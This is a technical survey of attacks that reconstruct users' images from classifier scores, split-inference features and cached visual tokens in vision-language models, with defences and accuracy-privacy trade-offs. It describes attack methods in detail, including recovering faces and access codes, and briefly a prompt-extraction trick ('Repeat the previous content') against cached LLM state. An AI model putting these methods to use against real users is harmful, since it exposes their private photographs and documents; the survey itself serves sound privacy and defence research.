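A generator like this guesses details that would otherwise be blurred. It also takes random numbers as input, and changing them produces a different picture from the same logits, for example with a dog facing the other way. In one reconstruction, a red T-shirt came out purple with a very different design. Such a sharp but wrong detail could mislead an investigator or a blackmailer about what was in the photograph, whereas blur would at least show that the decoder was uncertain. Teterwak and colleagues also took reconstructions of photographs that a standard ResNet-152 had classified correctly and fed them back into it. It assigned the original class to only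 49% of them.

Adversarial training seems to make this leak worse. In 76.5% of comparisons, people judged the reconstruction from an adversarially trained ResNet-152 closer to the original than the one from the standard version. The adversarially trained model's reconstructions also changed less when the random numbers changed, which suggests that its logits determined more of the image. Smith and colleagues found a similar trade-off between robustness and privacy for typical faces.

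### What the attacker needs

The main obstacle is getting the victim's scores. A service's operator can record them, but it normally receives the photograph too, so it has no need to reconstruct it. The attack matters mostly when someone shares the scores without the image, as when users post them or an app sends them to another company.

The attacker also has to query the same classifier once for every auxiliary image. For the CelebA decoder that means nearly 200,000 queries, which a service might notice or limit.

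Suitable auxiliary images have become easier to get. *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) describes an attacker who generates them with AI instead of collecting them. Much as in the 2019 attack, the attacker then sends the images to the classifier and trains a decoder on the scores it returns.

Some models return explanations of their predictions along with the scores. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied such models in *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* and warned that the explanations help an attacker reconstruct the image.

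Recent inversion research has mostly been about training data, as in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 work on mixup. The 2019 design still seems to be standard for recovering inputs. It is unclear how often people could recognise a submitted face when it is reconstructed from a modern face-recognition model's scores.

### Hiding the small scores

The simplest defence is to return only the winning label, which the survey *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026) recommends to limit inversion. The decoder can then produce, at best, a typical image of the class. Losing the scores may matter a lot to users when the model is classifying a medical scan, but very little when it is sorting holiday photographs.

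Ziqi Yang, the lead author of the 2019 attack, has also worked on defences that still return scores. *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2020) adds a second network, the *purifier*, that rewrites each list of scores before the service returns it. The purifier learns to make the lists more like a few common patterns while keeping the winning label. One version trains against a simulated attacker whose decoder keeps adapting to the rewritten scores.

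In *Purifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) developed the idea further by adding random noise and changing the labels of some training photographs. They compared their defence with several others on a FaceScrub classifier, training a new decoder against each one. Most of the others were designed to stop *membership inference* (working out whether a photograph was in the training set). MemGuard adds noise to the scores, Min-Max changes how the classifier trains, and model stacking combines several classifiers.

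| Defence | Accuracy on test photographs | Reconstruction error (MSE) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 0.0114 |
| MemGuard | 77.7% | 0.0117 |
| Min-Max | 68.3% | 0.0182 |
| Model stacking | 57.1% | 0.0417 |
| Label only | 77.7% | 0.0420 |
| Purifier | 77.5% | 0.0454 |

The gap between no defence and label only is the best available measure of what the other 529 scores reveal, since the error is almost four times as large without them. With fewer classes there is less to hide. On CIFAR10, which has ten classes, the error was 1.436 with all the scores and 1.441 with only the label, so the extra scores hardly helped the attacker. (The CIFAR10 errors are too large for pixel values between 0 and 1, so they are probably on a different scale from those for faces.)

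Purifier gives a higher error than returning only the label, but it can't really protect new photographs better, because an attacker can always ignore the other scores and use the winning label. The higher error probably comes from the changed labels on training photographs, or from a decoder that made poor use of the purified scores.

Pixel error may also exaggerate the benefit. Yang and colleagues had Microsoft's face-recognition service rate each reconstruction's similarity to the original from 0 to 1. The average was 0.14 with Purifier and 0.17 with MemGuard, which had barely changed the pixel error. The difference is small, and both scores are low. Perhaps the service works poorly on tiny reconstructed faces, or perhaps the attack recovers less of a person's identity than the published pictures suggest.

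Purification appears to affect users little. In the 2020 tests, it lowered accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points and changed the scores by less than 5.5%. However, large scores dominate the second figure, so a purifier can erase most of the detail in the small scores without changing that figure much. Purification therefore suits someone who only wants to know the model's confidence in its top answer, but not a doctor who wants to see how the model scored rarer diagnoses.

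Purification also needs suitable data. When Yang and colleagues trained the face classifier's purifier on CIFAR10 pictures instead of faces, accuracy fell to 50.3%. The 2020 purifier made predictions on faces take 1.5 times as long, and the more elaborate 2022 version made them take 18 times as long. MemGuard increased prediction time more than 5,000-fold.

Shortening the list of scores is a smaller sacrifice but protects less. The 2019 results suggest that returning only the top 10 of 530 scores hides the pose and some facial detail but not the general likeness. Rounding should have a similar effect, because rounding to two decimal places turns every score below 0.005 into zero. But Fredrikson and colleagues' encouraging results with rounding were for reconstructing typical faces, and its effect on recovering submitted photographs seems largely untested.

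In *One Parameter Defense*, Ye, Shen and colleagues (2022) perturb the scores with a method based on differential privacy. It keeps the classes in their original order, so the predicted label never changes, and it needs no extra training. They report that it reduces both inversion and membership inference. But it works partly by making confident predictions look uncertain and uncertain ones look confident, which defeats the purpose of showing the scores. The order of the unlikely classes also remains visible, and with hundreds of classes it could still reveal a good deal about the image. Their tests used only ten-class datasets, where this leak matters least.

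The protection also weakens if an attacker sees several noisy answers for the same image, so Ye and colleagues propose limiting how often a user can submit it. An attacker who doesn't have the image can't resubmit it, but the victim might submit it several times and share each result.

*Robust Privacy* (2026) proposes making the released prediction the same for all images close to the one submitted. This should hinder attackers who learn by making tiny changes to their own queries. It would probably do less to protect a submitted photograph, because images that differ by a few small pixel changes look the same to a person, and an attacker who recovers any one of them has, for most purposes, recovered the photograph.

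## Recovering images from features sent between a device and a server

A classifier returns at most a few thousand scores for a photograph, but its early layers can produce hundreds of thousands of features. In *split inference*, the device runs those early layers and sends the features to a server every time someone uses the model.

Phones, cameras and sensors often lack the memory, computing power or battery to run a large network, so split inference runs only the first few layers on the device. The device sends the resulting features to a server, which runs the remaining layers and returns the answer. This can be faster than running the whole network on the device, and it can use less bandwidth than uploading the image if the features are smaller than the image.

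Dong, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks*, dispute what they describe as the usual assumption in earlier work, that split inference is private because the photograph never leaves the device. He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, gave two reasons to expect an inference input to be harder to recover than a training image: the model's weights contain no trace of the input, and a user may submit an image quite unlike the training data. But the server's operator also has the features, which the device calculated from that one image.

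The attacker in most of this research is the operator, though someone who intercepts the transmission would be in much the same position.

### Searching for a match or training a decoder

Reconstructing an image from its features is called *feature inversion*, and there are two main ways to do it. Let f be the layers on the device, x₀ the private image and v = f(x₀) the features that the server receives. An attacker who knows the weights of f can search for an image with matching features:

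x* = argmin_x ‖f(x) − v‖² + λ TV(x).

TV is the *total variation*, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ_{i,j} √(|x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j}|² + |x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j}|²).

This simple image prior favours smooth areas over noise. The constant λ sets the prior's weight, and it has to be larger for deeper splits, where the features determine less of the image. He et al. start from a plain grey image and adjust its pixels over 500 steps for shallow splits and 5,000 for deep ones.

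The alternative is to train a decoder g on m pairs of images and features:

g = argmin_g (1/m) Σ_i ‖g(f(x_i)) − x_i‖².

An attacker can also train a decoder to reconstruct images from features, as Yang and colleagues did from scores. The reconstructions blur for the same reason. To train the decoder, the attacker needs the features for a set of known images, but not the model's weights. The trained decoder reconstructs an image in a single pass, whereas the search has to start again for each image.

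He and colleagues also tried an attack for an operator who has the server's layers, f₂, but doesn't have the device's weights and can't query the device's layers. The attack trains a substitute f′ for the device's layers until f₂(f′(x)) gives known images their correct labels, then runs the search on f′.

### What depth and knowledge change

The 2019 experiments used a small network for handwritten digits and another for CIFAR10, whose colour pictures are 32 × 32 pixels. The CIFAR10 network has six convolutional layers. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between originals and reconstructions for three split points, and He and colleagues treated reconstructions scoring below 0.3 as unrecognisable.

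| What the attacker has | After layer 1 | After layer 4 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (search) | 0.996 | 0.694 | 0.163 |
| Queries and similar images (decoder) | 0.999 | 0.680 | 0.220 |
| Queries and random noise (decoder) | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.044 |
| Similar images and the network's structure (substitute) | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.010 |
| Similar images only (substitute) | 0.155 | 0.047 | 0.079 |

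The first layer hides almost nothing from an attacker who has the weights or can query it. It produces 64 numbers at each position, while the image has only three. Even a decoder trained only on random noise recovered real pictures almost perfectly, without any knowledge of what pictures look like. By the fourth layer, that knowledge mattered a great deal. The decoder trained on similar pictures scored 0.680, and the one trained on noise scored 0.293.

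After the sixth layer, the decoder did slightly better than the search, even though the search used the weights. This is presumably because total variation is a much weaker prior than what a decoder learns from thousands of pictures. Neither score reached the threshold for recognisable images, but a decoder trained on the classifier's own training set barely reached it, at 0.312.

In the digit network, reconstructions became much worse at the first fully connected layer, where each output depends on every input rather than just a small patch. Designers rarely split a network that late, because a small device usually runs only a few convolutional layers.

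### Searching among faces

Later attacks replaced total variation with generators of realistic images, as attacks on training data had done. *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses StyleGAN2, a face generator whose early blocks set the overall appearance of a face and whose later blocks add detail.

Their method, *progressive feature optimisation* (PFO), first searches for a generator input that produces a face giving roughly the right features. It then adjusts the numbers passing between the generator's blocks, from the first block to the last, which allows faces that no ordinary input could produce. A limit on the size of each adjustment keeps the result looking like a face.

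The team divided each target network into six blocks and split it at three increasingly deep points. The private faces came from CelebA, and nobody in them appeared in the CelebA photographs used to train the generator. The ResNet-18 in this test judged whether faces were attractive, from images of 64 × 64 pixels. These are the SSIM scores:

| Target and attack | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
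| ResNet-18, search from 2019 | 0.731 | 0.603 | 0.310 |
| ResNet-18, decoder from 2019 | 0.764 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| ResNet-18, PFO | 0.945 | 0.857 | 0.697 |
| ResNet-18, PFO with a generator of Flickr faces | 0.922 | 0.769 | 0.537 |
| ResNet-18, PFO without the weights | 0.591 | 0.534 | 0.393 |
| ResNet-152 at 224 × 224, PFO with a generator of Flickr faces | 0.711 | 0.658 | 0.560 |

At the first split, PFO nearly reproduced the photograph, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 33 decibels. Its advantage over the 2019 decoder shrank at deeper splits. At the third split it was only slightly ahead, and it fell behind when its generator was trained on a different collection of faces. Suitable auxiliary data seems to matter about as much as the newer method.

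The scores for CLIP-RN50, the image network of a vision-language model, are harder to interpret. PSNR was only 15 to 17 decibels, lower than for ResNet-152 at the first two splits, but SSIM was higher at 0.74 to 0.83. Qiu and colleagues did not ask people whether they recognised anyone, which would have been more informative than either measure.

PFO takes 20,000 steps per image and works best with access to the weights of the device's layers. It may suit an operator interested in a few particular photographs, but running it on everything a service receives would take a lot of compute.

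### Reconstruction from a few thousand examples

*What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) presents *FIA-Flow*, an attack that doesn't need the model's weights and reconstructs each image in one pass. It trains on at most 4,096 image-feature pairs, compared with the 1.28 million images in ImageNet's training set.

It needs so few because it relies mostly on existing models for its knowledge of images. One is an *autoencoder*, which compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and can turn the latent back into an image. FIA-Flow first trains a network to translate the features into a latent. Decoding this latent directly gives a blurry picture, so a second network, adapted from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, corrects it before decoding.

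The team tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In the table, "right class" is how often a ResNet-50 classified the reconstruction under the original photograph's correct label. For "same object", the vision-language model GPT-4o-mini described the original and the reconstruction, then judged whether the two descriptions were of the same main object.

| Network | Split | PSNR (decibels) | Right class | Same object |
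|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | End of layer group 1 | 30.0 | 71.3% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Within layer group 3 | 26.3 | 69.8% | 63.4% |
| ResNet-50 | End of layer group 4 | 20.3 | 36.8% | 18.0% |
| AlexNet | Last convolutional layer | 20.6 | 28.8% | 16.6% |
| Swin-B | Second of four stages | 27.3 | 70.6% | 63.2% |
| YOLO11n (object detector) | Layer 8 | 20.9 | 23.6% | 23.9% |
| DINOv2-B | Last block | 20.1 | 42.8% | 30.4% |

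Moving the split from the first group of ResNet-50's layers to the third did little to protect the images. Only a split in the fourth group made a large difference, and that requires the device to run nearly the whole network. Even then, with 128 training pairs, an attack using features from the fourth group produced the right class 27.7% of the time and the same object 12.5% of the time.

These measures of privacy loss are coarse, because a reconstruction that shows a convincing spaniel passes both tests even if the user photographed a different spaniel. For the shallow splits, the high PSNR shows that the attack recovered much of the actual picture. For the deep ones, much of the detail must come from the generator. When Ren and colleagues let the correcting network take five steps instead of one, the pictures recovered from ResNet-50's last group became easier to recognise but slightly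 less accurate, with "same object" rising from 18.0% to 37.3% and PSNR falling from 20.3 to 19.6 decibels.

### Modelling what the features leave open

FIA-Flow returns one image for each set of features, although many images could have produced them. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, model this uncertainty directly. One network predicts the average latent μ(v) of the images that fit the features v. Another predicts a matrix A that describes how those latents vary around the average, including how neighbouring values vary together. The attack then draws a random starting point,

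z₀ = μ(v) + Aε,

where ε is a list of independent random numbers from a normal distribution. A third network moves z₀ in small steps towards the latent of a realistic image. It also receives the features at every step, so they keep guiding the details as it adds them.

The team tested the attack on five networks: ConvNeXt-B, Swin-B, DINOv3, SigLIP 2 and PE-Spatial. They used 68,410 images for training and 4,474 for testing, all 512 × 512 pixels. The attack needed neither the weights nor the position of the split. Its results were consistently but modestly better than those of FIA-Flow, which was retrained on the same data and run in its usual single step. LPIPS, for which lower is better, ranged from 0.154 to 0.197 across the five networks for the new method and from 0.176 to 0.218 for FIA-Flow. A vision-language model found the same main object in 72% to 75% of the new method's reconstructions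 and in 70% to 74% of FIA-Flow's.

FIA-Flow's PSNR was about one decibel higher on every network. This is a known trade-off. The blurry average has the lowest squared error, and a sharp image adds error wherever its details are wrong. When Perera and colleagues started from the average alone, PSNR for ConvNeXt rose from 20.8 to 21.2 decibels, but LPIPS worsened from 0.171 to 0.262.

Each random draw gives a different image for the same features, so sharp details may be invented, as they may be in the reconstructions generated from scores. Perera and colleagues also see legitimate uses. For example, when a camera that sends only features raises an alert, a person could check the scene in a reconstructed image.

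### Dropped, merged and shuffled tokens

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a *token*. ViT-B/16 turns a 224 × 224 image into 196 tokens of 768 numbers each. Vision-language models also use image tokens and may cache data computed from them. Some systems drop tokens or merge similar ones to save computation, and others shuffle them before sending them to the server. Any of these steps might seem to hide the image.

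An ordinary decoder reconstructs images poorly when the tokens are shuffled, because it relies on each token being in its usual place. In *Position Matters* (Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi, 2026), shuffling the tokens of ViT-B/16 reduced the decoder's average SSIM across all split points from 0.700 to 0.246.

But shuffling the tokens does not protect the image. The server can still classify a shuffled image because the blocks of a transformer process tokens as an unordered set. Classification also depends on where each patch came from, so the network adds a *positional embedding*, a pattern of numbers specific to the position, to each token at the start. An attacker can use this same information to put the tokens back in order. A simple linear classifier could identify the original positions almost perfectly in the early blocks, and a small transformer remained accurate in the later ones.

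Leggio and colleagues built an attack around this. It moves each token to its predicted position, fills any gaps with a network trained to guess missing tokens, and passes the result to a decoder. They trained it on a quarter of ImageNet's training images. The attack did about as well on shuffled tokens as a decoder did on tokens in the right order.

Dropping or merging tokens protects more because it discards some of the information. Leggio and colleagues chose how much to remove using a score that balanced privacy against accuracy, which usually left fewer than 60 of the 196 tokens at the split after the fourth block. For ViT-B/16, reconstructions became substantially worse only at late splits. They also tested MAE-B/16, which has the same structure but was first trained to fill in hidden parts of images. Reconstructions from its features had an SSIM above 0.5 at every depth they tested,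 probably because learning to reconstruct images trains a network to keep their details, even in its deeper layers.

Their defence removes the positional embeddings from the device's part of the network, then retrains the device's blocks one at a time so that the server's final answers stay close to the originals. Leggio and colleagues retrained the attack against the defended network, which makes this a fairer test than many. With shuffled tokens, SSIM for ViT-B/16 stayed between 0.36 and 0.39 for splits after blocks 2 to 8, and classification accuracy was 78% to 81%. For MAE-B/16, SSIM rose from 0.38 after block 2 to 0.50 after block 8.

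They also tried training the device's blocks against a network that guesses positions. This kept SSIM below 0.4 for MAE-B/16 and changed the model's accuracy by at most about one point. For ViT-B/16, it lowered SSIM to between 0.21 and 0.29, but accuracy fell by 6 to 13 points.

### Deeper splits and networks trained to hide the input

A deeper split usually protects images better, but it gives the device more work, which splitting is meant to reduce. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (Okada and Nishio, 2026) divided a ResNet-18 at four points, and the device's part grew from about 1,700 parameters at the shallowest split to 2.8 million at the deepest. The results for ResNet-50 and MAE-B/16 also show that an extra layer on the device doesn't reliably improve privacy.

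Other defences keep the same split between device and server but change what the features contain. *NoPeek* trains the network to keep the correlation between the image and its features low. *DISCO* learns which groups of features to remove before the device sends the rest.

Qiu and colleagues ran PFO against NoPeek and DISCO at the shallowest split of their ResNet-18. NoPeek lowered SSIM from 0.945 to 0.785 and PSNR from 33.1 to 22.4 decibels, while DISCO lowered SSIM only to 0.922. Ren and colleagues found that DISCO protected images better than NoPeek with added noise at the end of ResNet-50's first layer group. FIA-Flow recovered the same object in 70.1% of images without a defence, 55.0% under NoPeek with added noise, and 44.8% under DISCO. Both defences have adjustable strength, so which one protects better may depend mostly on the settings. At the strengths tested, neither prevented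 recognisable reconstructions.

In tests by Perera and colleagues, heavily compressing the features with JPEG protected images better than DISCO and reduced accuracy less, although JPEG is an ordinary photo format that wasn't designed as a privacy defence. On ConvNeXt, DISCO lowered classification accuracy by 2.0 points from 86.4% and worsened the attack's LPIPS from 0.171 to 0.227. JPEG lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points and worsened LPIPS to 0.353. An existing model's score for outlining objects in the reconstructions fell from 65.9% to 60.2% with DISCO and to 37.7% with JPEG.

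*Quantized-TinyLLaVA* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit in a vision-language model that a device and a server train together. Storing each feature value in 2 bits instead of 16 cut the data sent by about 87.5%, maintained performance on five benchmarks, and made the features harder to invert. Compression seems worth trying first, since a split system often needs it anyway. But the JPEG result comes from one network, and an LPIPS of 0.353 doesn't mean a face would be unrecognisable.

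### A mathematical limit on reconstruction

A better attack may succeed where the ones in all of these tests failed. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, instead derived a minimum error for an attacker who receives features with random noise added. They assume that the attacker knows everything about the device's layers except the random noise.

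A single layer shows the idea. Suppose the device multiplies each pixel x by a constant a and adds noise n with average zero and variance σ², so the server receives

e = ax + n.

An attacker can divide e by a to get x + n/a. This estimate of x is *unbiased*, meaning its average over many draws of the noise is the true pixel value. Its average squared error is σ²/a².

No unbiased attacker can do better if the noise follows a normal distribution. The proof uses *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the probability of the received value depends on the pixel:

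I = E[(∂ log p(e; x)/∂x)²] = E[(a(e − ax)/σ²)²] = a²/σ².

By the Cramér–Rao inequality, an unbiased estimate has an average squared error of at least 1/I, which here equals σ²/a². With pixel values between 0 and 1, a = 2 and σ = 0.5, the minimum error is 0.0625, which corresponds to a PSNR of about 12 decibels.

In a real network, each feature depends on many pixels. The Jacobian matrix J takes the place of a, and lists how much each feature changes when each pixel changes slightly. For an image with d pixel values, Maeng and colleagues average the Fisher information over them:

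dFIL = Tr(JᵀJ) / (dσ²).

Tr is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. An unbiased attacker's error per pixel value is at least 1/dFIL. A designer can calculate this bound for any image and add enough noise to reach a chosen value. However, the network must use smooth functions instead of steps such as setting negative numbers to zero.

### Why an image prior beats the first limit

Almost every attack in this field is biased. Suppose that pixels average 0.5 across all images, with variance τ². An attacker who ignores the features and always guesses 0.5 has an average squared error of τ², however much noise the device adds. With enough noise, σ²/a², the lower limit on an unbiased attacker's error, is larger than τ², so always guessing 0.5 gives a smaller error than any unbiased attack can.

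It is better still to combine the guess with the features. If the pixel values also follow a normal distribution, the best estimate lies between e/a and 0.5, and its average error is

1 / (a²/σ² + 1/τ²).

With τ = 0.25 and the earlier values of a and σ, this is 1/(16 + 16), or about 0.031, half the unbiased minimum. A face generator similarly pulls every reconstruction towards plausible faces, but on a larger scale.

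Maeng and colleagues therefore derived a second limit that applies to any attacker:

average error ≥ 1 / (E[dFIL] + Tr(𝒥)/d).

Here 𝒥 is the Fisher information of the distribution of images, and describes how much an attacker could know before seeing any features. In the one-pixel example it contributes 1/τ², so the formula gives exactly 0.031.

Nobody knows the exact distribution of real photographs, so 𝒥 has to be estimated from examples. An estimate that is too low makes the protection look stronger than it is. The limit held in tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 when Maeng and colleagues first blurred the distribution by adding noise to the images themselves (standard deviation 0.25). With much less of this noise (0.01), an attack's error on CIFAR-10 fell below the limit. They therefore call the limit a guideline when the distribution is unknown.

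It is also an average over images, so it may understate how much some photographs leak, and it limits only pixel error. *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (2026) improves the limit by accounting for how the network loses information unevenly, and estimates the image distribution with modern generative models. According to the paper, a reconstruction with a high squared error can still reveal sensitive content. For example, a face could be recognizable even if the lighting and background are wrong.

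### What noise costs in accuracy

Maeng and colleagues measured how much noise degrades a ResNet-18 that classifies CIFAR-10 images with 92.7% accuracy. They compared adding noise alone with a method that also trains the network to tolerate the noise, compresses the features, and encourages a strong signal relative to the noise.

| Split | 1/dFIL | Noise only | Noise with the other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
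| After the first layer | 10 | 10.7% | 74.4% |
| After the first layer | 100 | 10.1% | 58.0% |
| After block 4 | 10 | 22.1% | 91.4% |
| After block 4 | 100 | 12.9% | 84.3% |
| After block 6 | 10 | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| After block 6 | 100 | 33.5% | 87.6% |

Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so adding noise without the other changes made the early split useless. With those changes, a split after block 4 lost little accuracy at the lower noise level. The early split loses more accuracy because its features depend more strongly on individual pixels, so reaching the same dFIL takes more noise.

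Retraining isn't always possible, since many companies don't let customers modify their models. Okada and Nishio add a small trainable network, an *adapter*, on the device just before noise is added. With it, a CIFAR-10 classifier that normally scores 89.4% kept about 88% accuracy under noise with σ = 1.0. They report that the features still resist inversion, but they assume a weaker attacker than Maeng and colleagues do, one without access to the adapter.

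The amount of noise alone is also a poor measure of privacy. In the one-layer example, the minimum error is σ²/a², so doubling both the noise and the strength of the features leaves it unchanged. An adapter that learns to withstand noise might do so partly by making the features stronger, which would undo some of the privacy that the noise provided. Setting the noise based on dFIL avoids this, because stronger features then require more noise.

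## Recovering images from cached tokens in vision-language models

A vision-language model that runs entirely on a server computes features of the user's picture there, similar to those a device sends in split inference, and the server may keep them after it has answered. Zhou, Wu and Jiang (2026), in *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, tested whether someone who can read these features can recover text from the picture, such as an access code. They usually recovered the text with two models, but never recovered a complete code with three others.

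### Visual tokens with and without an encoder

Like a vision transformer, a vision-language model works on patches of the picture. It converts them into *visual tokens*, each a list of a few thousand numbers, the same length as the list for a text token. The language model then processes the visual and text tokens together.

Most vision-language models convert the patches into tokens in two steps. A *vision encoder*, usually a transformer with dozens of layers, processes all the patches together, so the numbers it produces for each patch also depend on the rest of the picture. A small network called a *projector* then turns these numbers into tokens, often merging neighbouring patches to save computation.

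A few models have no encoder. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* describes one that replaces the encoder with "a single matrix multiplication, positional embedding and normalizations", which reduces delay and memory use. Other Gemma 4 models have encoders with 150 or 550 million parameters, according to Google's *Gemma 4 12B the developer guide*. Zhou and his co-authors call their model simply "Gemma4", but their description fits only the 12B version.

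Without an encoder, a token is roughly

t = Wp + e,

where p lists the pixel values of one patch, W is a fixed matrix, and e depends on the patch's position. The patches are 48 × 48 pixels, as Grootendorst, in *A Visual Guide to Gemma 4 12B*, explains, so each has 6,912 colour values. The tokens have 3,840 numbers, too few to store every possible patch exactly. But a patch of a document is mostly blank paper with a few strokes, which takes far fewer numbers to describe. A decoder can learn to undo W approximately from examples. Undoing dozens of encoder layers is much harder.

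### Why servers keep the cache

In each attention layer, the model computes a key k and a value v for every token. When it writes a new word, it compares that word's query q with all the earlier keys and mixes the values accordingly:

output = Σ_j a_j v_j, where a_j is proportional to exp(q·k_j / √d),

and d is the length of a key. The earlier keys and values stay the same as the answer grows, so the server stores them in a *KV cache* instead of recomputing them for every word.

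The cache is still useful after the answer is finished, because the server can skip most of the work of processing the picture if the user asks a second question about it. *Visual Cache Reuse for Efficient Multimodal Inference* (2026) notes that attention computation grows with the square of the input's length, which delays the first word of the answer. It also proposes reusing cached data for the unchanged patches of a slightly different image, such as the next screenshot in a series. Reusing patches this way requires a much larger cache.

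Some services share cached data between users. *CachePrune* (2026) describes how an ordinary customer can exploit this by guessing part of another user's prompt and checking whether the server has already cached it. Guessing a photograph this way would be very difficult, because the guess would have to match its patches exactly.

An attacker who can read the cache doesn't need this kind of probing. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) reconstructed text prompts from cached keys and values, in one case by adding an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" and letting the model continue. Zhou and colleagues assume similar access, for instance through a log, a plugin or the connection between two machines, but don't show how an attacker would get it.

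### Reading access codes from the tokens

The main test used synthetic document pages, each with a five-character code on a cluttered background. The code's position and size varied. The attack used a decoder to turn the tokens into an image, then picked out regions that looked like text, and a separate network read the characters. Only the network's most confident reading counted.

The codes on the test pages never appeared in training, so the attack could not succeed by memorising them. Lucky guesses are also implausible, since 26 letters and 10 digits give about 60 million possible codes. To train the decoder, the attacker needs tokens for other, similar pages, which a public copy of the model could generate.

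Zhou and colleagues used the same decoder design for every model and trained it separately on each one's tokens. As a control, they also shuffled the tokens' positions before decoding. A decoder that still did well would be relying on what test pages usually look like instead of on the particular page. The largest test used 192 pages for training and 48 for testing:

| Model | Vision encoder | Codes read exactly | Characters read correctly | Edge correlation |
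|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 | No | 42 of 48 | 96.3% | 0.851 |
| Fuyu | No | 46 of 48 | 99.2% | 0.912 |
| Qwen3-VL | Yes | 0 of 48 | 5.4% | 0.066 |
| InternVL | Yes | 0 of 48 | 27.9% | 0.360 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Yes | 0 of 48 | 4.6% | 0.036 |

The edge correlation compares the outlines in the reconstruction with those in the original. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 when the outlines are unrelated.

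The samples are small, but the gap is far too large to be chance. For Gemma4, 42 of 48 is consistent with a true success rate of about 75% to 94%, while zero of 48 is consistent with a rate up to about 6%. For all five models, the attack almost always found the right region of the page, so the difference was in whether it could read the code there.

However, InternVL's tokens leaked part of the codes. The attack got 28% of characters right, or between one and two per code, compared with about 3% for guessing. In a smaller test with 96 training pages, it got only 18% to 21%, so a decoder trained on thousands of pages might do considerably better.

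On synthetic pages with decoy codes, the attack read 15 of 24 targets from Gemma4's tokens and never chose a decoy. There is much less evidence that it works on real documents. The team tested it on 22 public images of receipts, invoices and bills without retraining the decoder. The edge correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.008 for shuffled tokens, and the word "Received" was readable on one receipt. The team doesn't report how much of the text was readable.

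### From the tokens to the cache

The codes in these tests came from the visual tokens, which a server may store separately from the KV cache. For the cache, Zhou and colleagues report only edge correlations. Keys and values from Gemma4's first layer (layer 0) gave a correlation of 0.4202, compared with 0.0045 when shuffled. The correlation fell to 0.166 at layer 6 and 0.153 at layer 12.

These figures probably come from the drone photographs of power lines that the team used to test scene recovery. Gemma4's visual tokens scored 0.311 on those photographs. The cache therefore reveals the rough structure of a picture, but nobody in this study read a code from it. Someone probably could, at least at layer 0, because the model computes that layer's keys and values almost directly from the tokens.

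The decline with depth offers little protection against someone who can read the whole cache, because the server needs every layer's keys and values, including layer 0's, to continue the conversation. Depth matters more in split inference, where the attacker may see only what a later layer sends on. The numbers that pass from one Gemma4 layer to the next also became harder to decode, and their edge correlation fell from 0.314 at layer 0 to 0.096 at layer 12.

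### A finer grid reveals more than longer tokens

Gemma4 represented each test page as a 12-row by 22-column grid of tokens. To find out what made the codes readable, Zhou and colleagues shortened the tokens in one test and merged neighbouring tokens (*spatial pooling*) in others. They trained a new attack on each version.

| Change to Gemma4's tokens | Grid | Total numbers | Codes read exactly | Characters read correctly |
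|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 × 22 | 1,013,760 | 21 of 24 | 96.7% |
| Shorter tokens | 12 × 22 | 304,128 | 16 of 24 | 93.3% |
| Half the rows | 6 × 22 | 506,880 | 0 of 24 | 30.0% |
| Half the columns | 12 × 11 | 506,880 | 0 of 24 | 20.0% |
| A third of the rows | 4 × 22 | 337,920 | 0 of 24 | 19.2% |
| Two-thirds of the rows, half the columns | 8 × 11 | 337,920 | 0 of 24 | 1.7% |
| Half the rows and columns | 6 × 11 | 253,440 | 0 of 24 | 7.5% |

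Removing 70% of the numbers from every token left most codes readable, but halving the token count left none readable, even though it kept more numbers in total.

The formula for tokens without an encoder suggests why. If pooling averages four neighbouring tokens, as it usually does, the result is

(t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄)/4 = W(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄)/4 + ē,

where ē is the average of the position terms. Apart from the effect of normalisation, this is the token for four patches laid on top of one another. The strokes of different characters overlap, and the decoder has to guess which belongs where. Shortening a token loses some information about its patch but doesn't mix it with the neighbours.

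Zhou and colleagues also argue that columns matter more than rows because text runs horizontally. The evidence for this is weaker, since the 24 codes contain only 120 characters, of which the attack read 36 correctly with half the rows and 24 with half the columns. Rows clearly matter too, because the attack read no complete codes with half the rows and all 22 columns.

### Are tokens from an encoder safe?

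A decoder's failure to recover an image doesn't prove that the information is gone, although the paper's title calls the encoder a privacy boundary. On the power-line photographs, Qwen3-VL's final visual tokens gave an edge correlation of 0.021, while the encoder's output before pooling gave 0.001, no better than shuffled tokens. But the model computes the final tokens from that earlier output, so the earlier output must contain at least as much information about the picture, even though the decoder failed to extract it.

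A more basic objection is that these models can read text in images. The language model receives the picture only through the encoder's output, so when it transcribes a sign correctly, that output must have preserved the text. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly read the name "Robert C. Atkins" from tokens that a decoder could turn only into badly distorted letters. With another image, the decoder reconstructed the words clearly but the model answered incorrectly.

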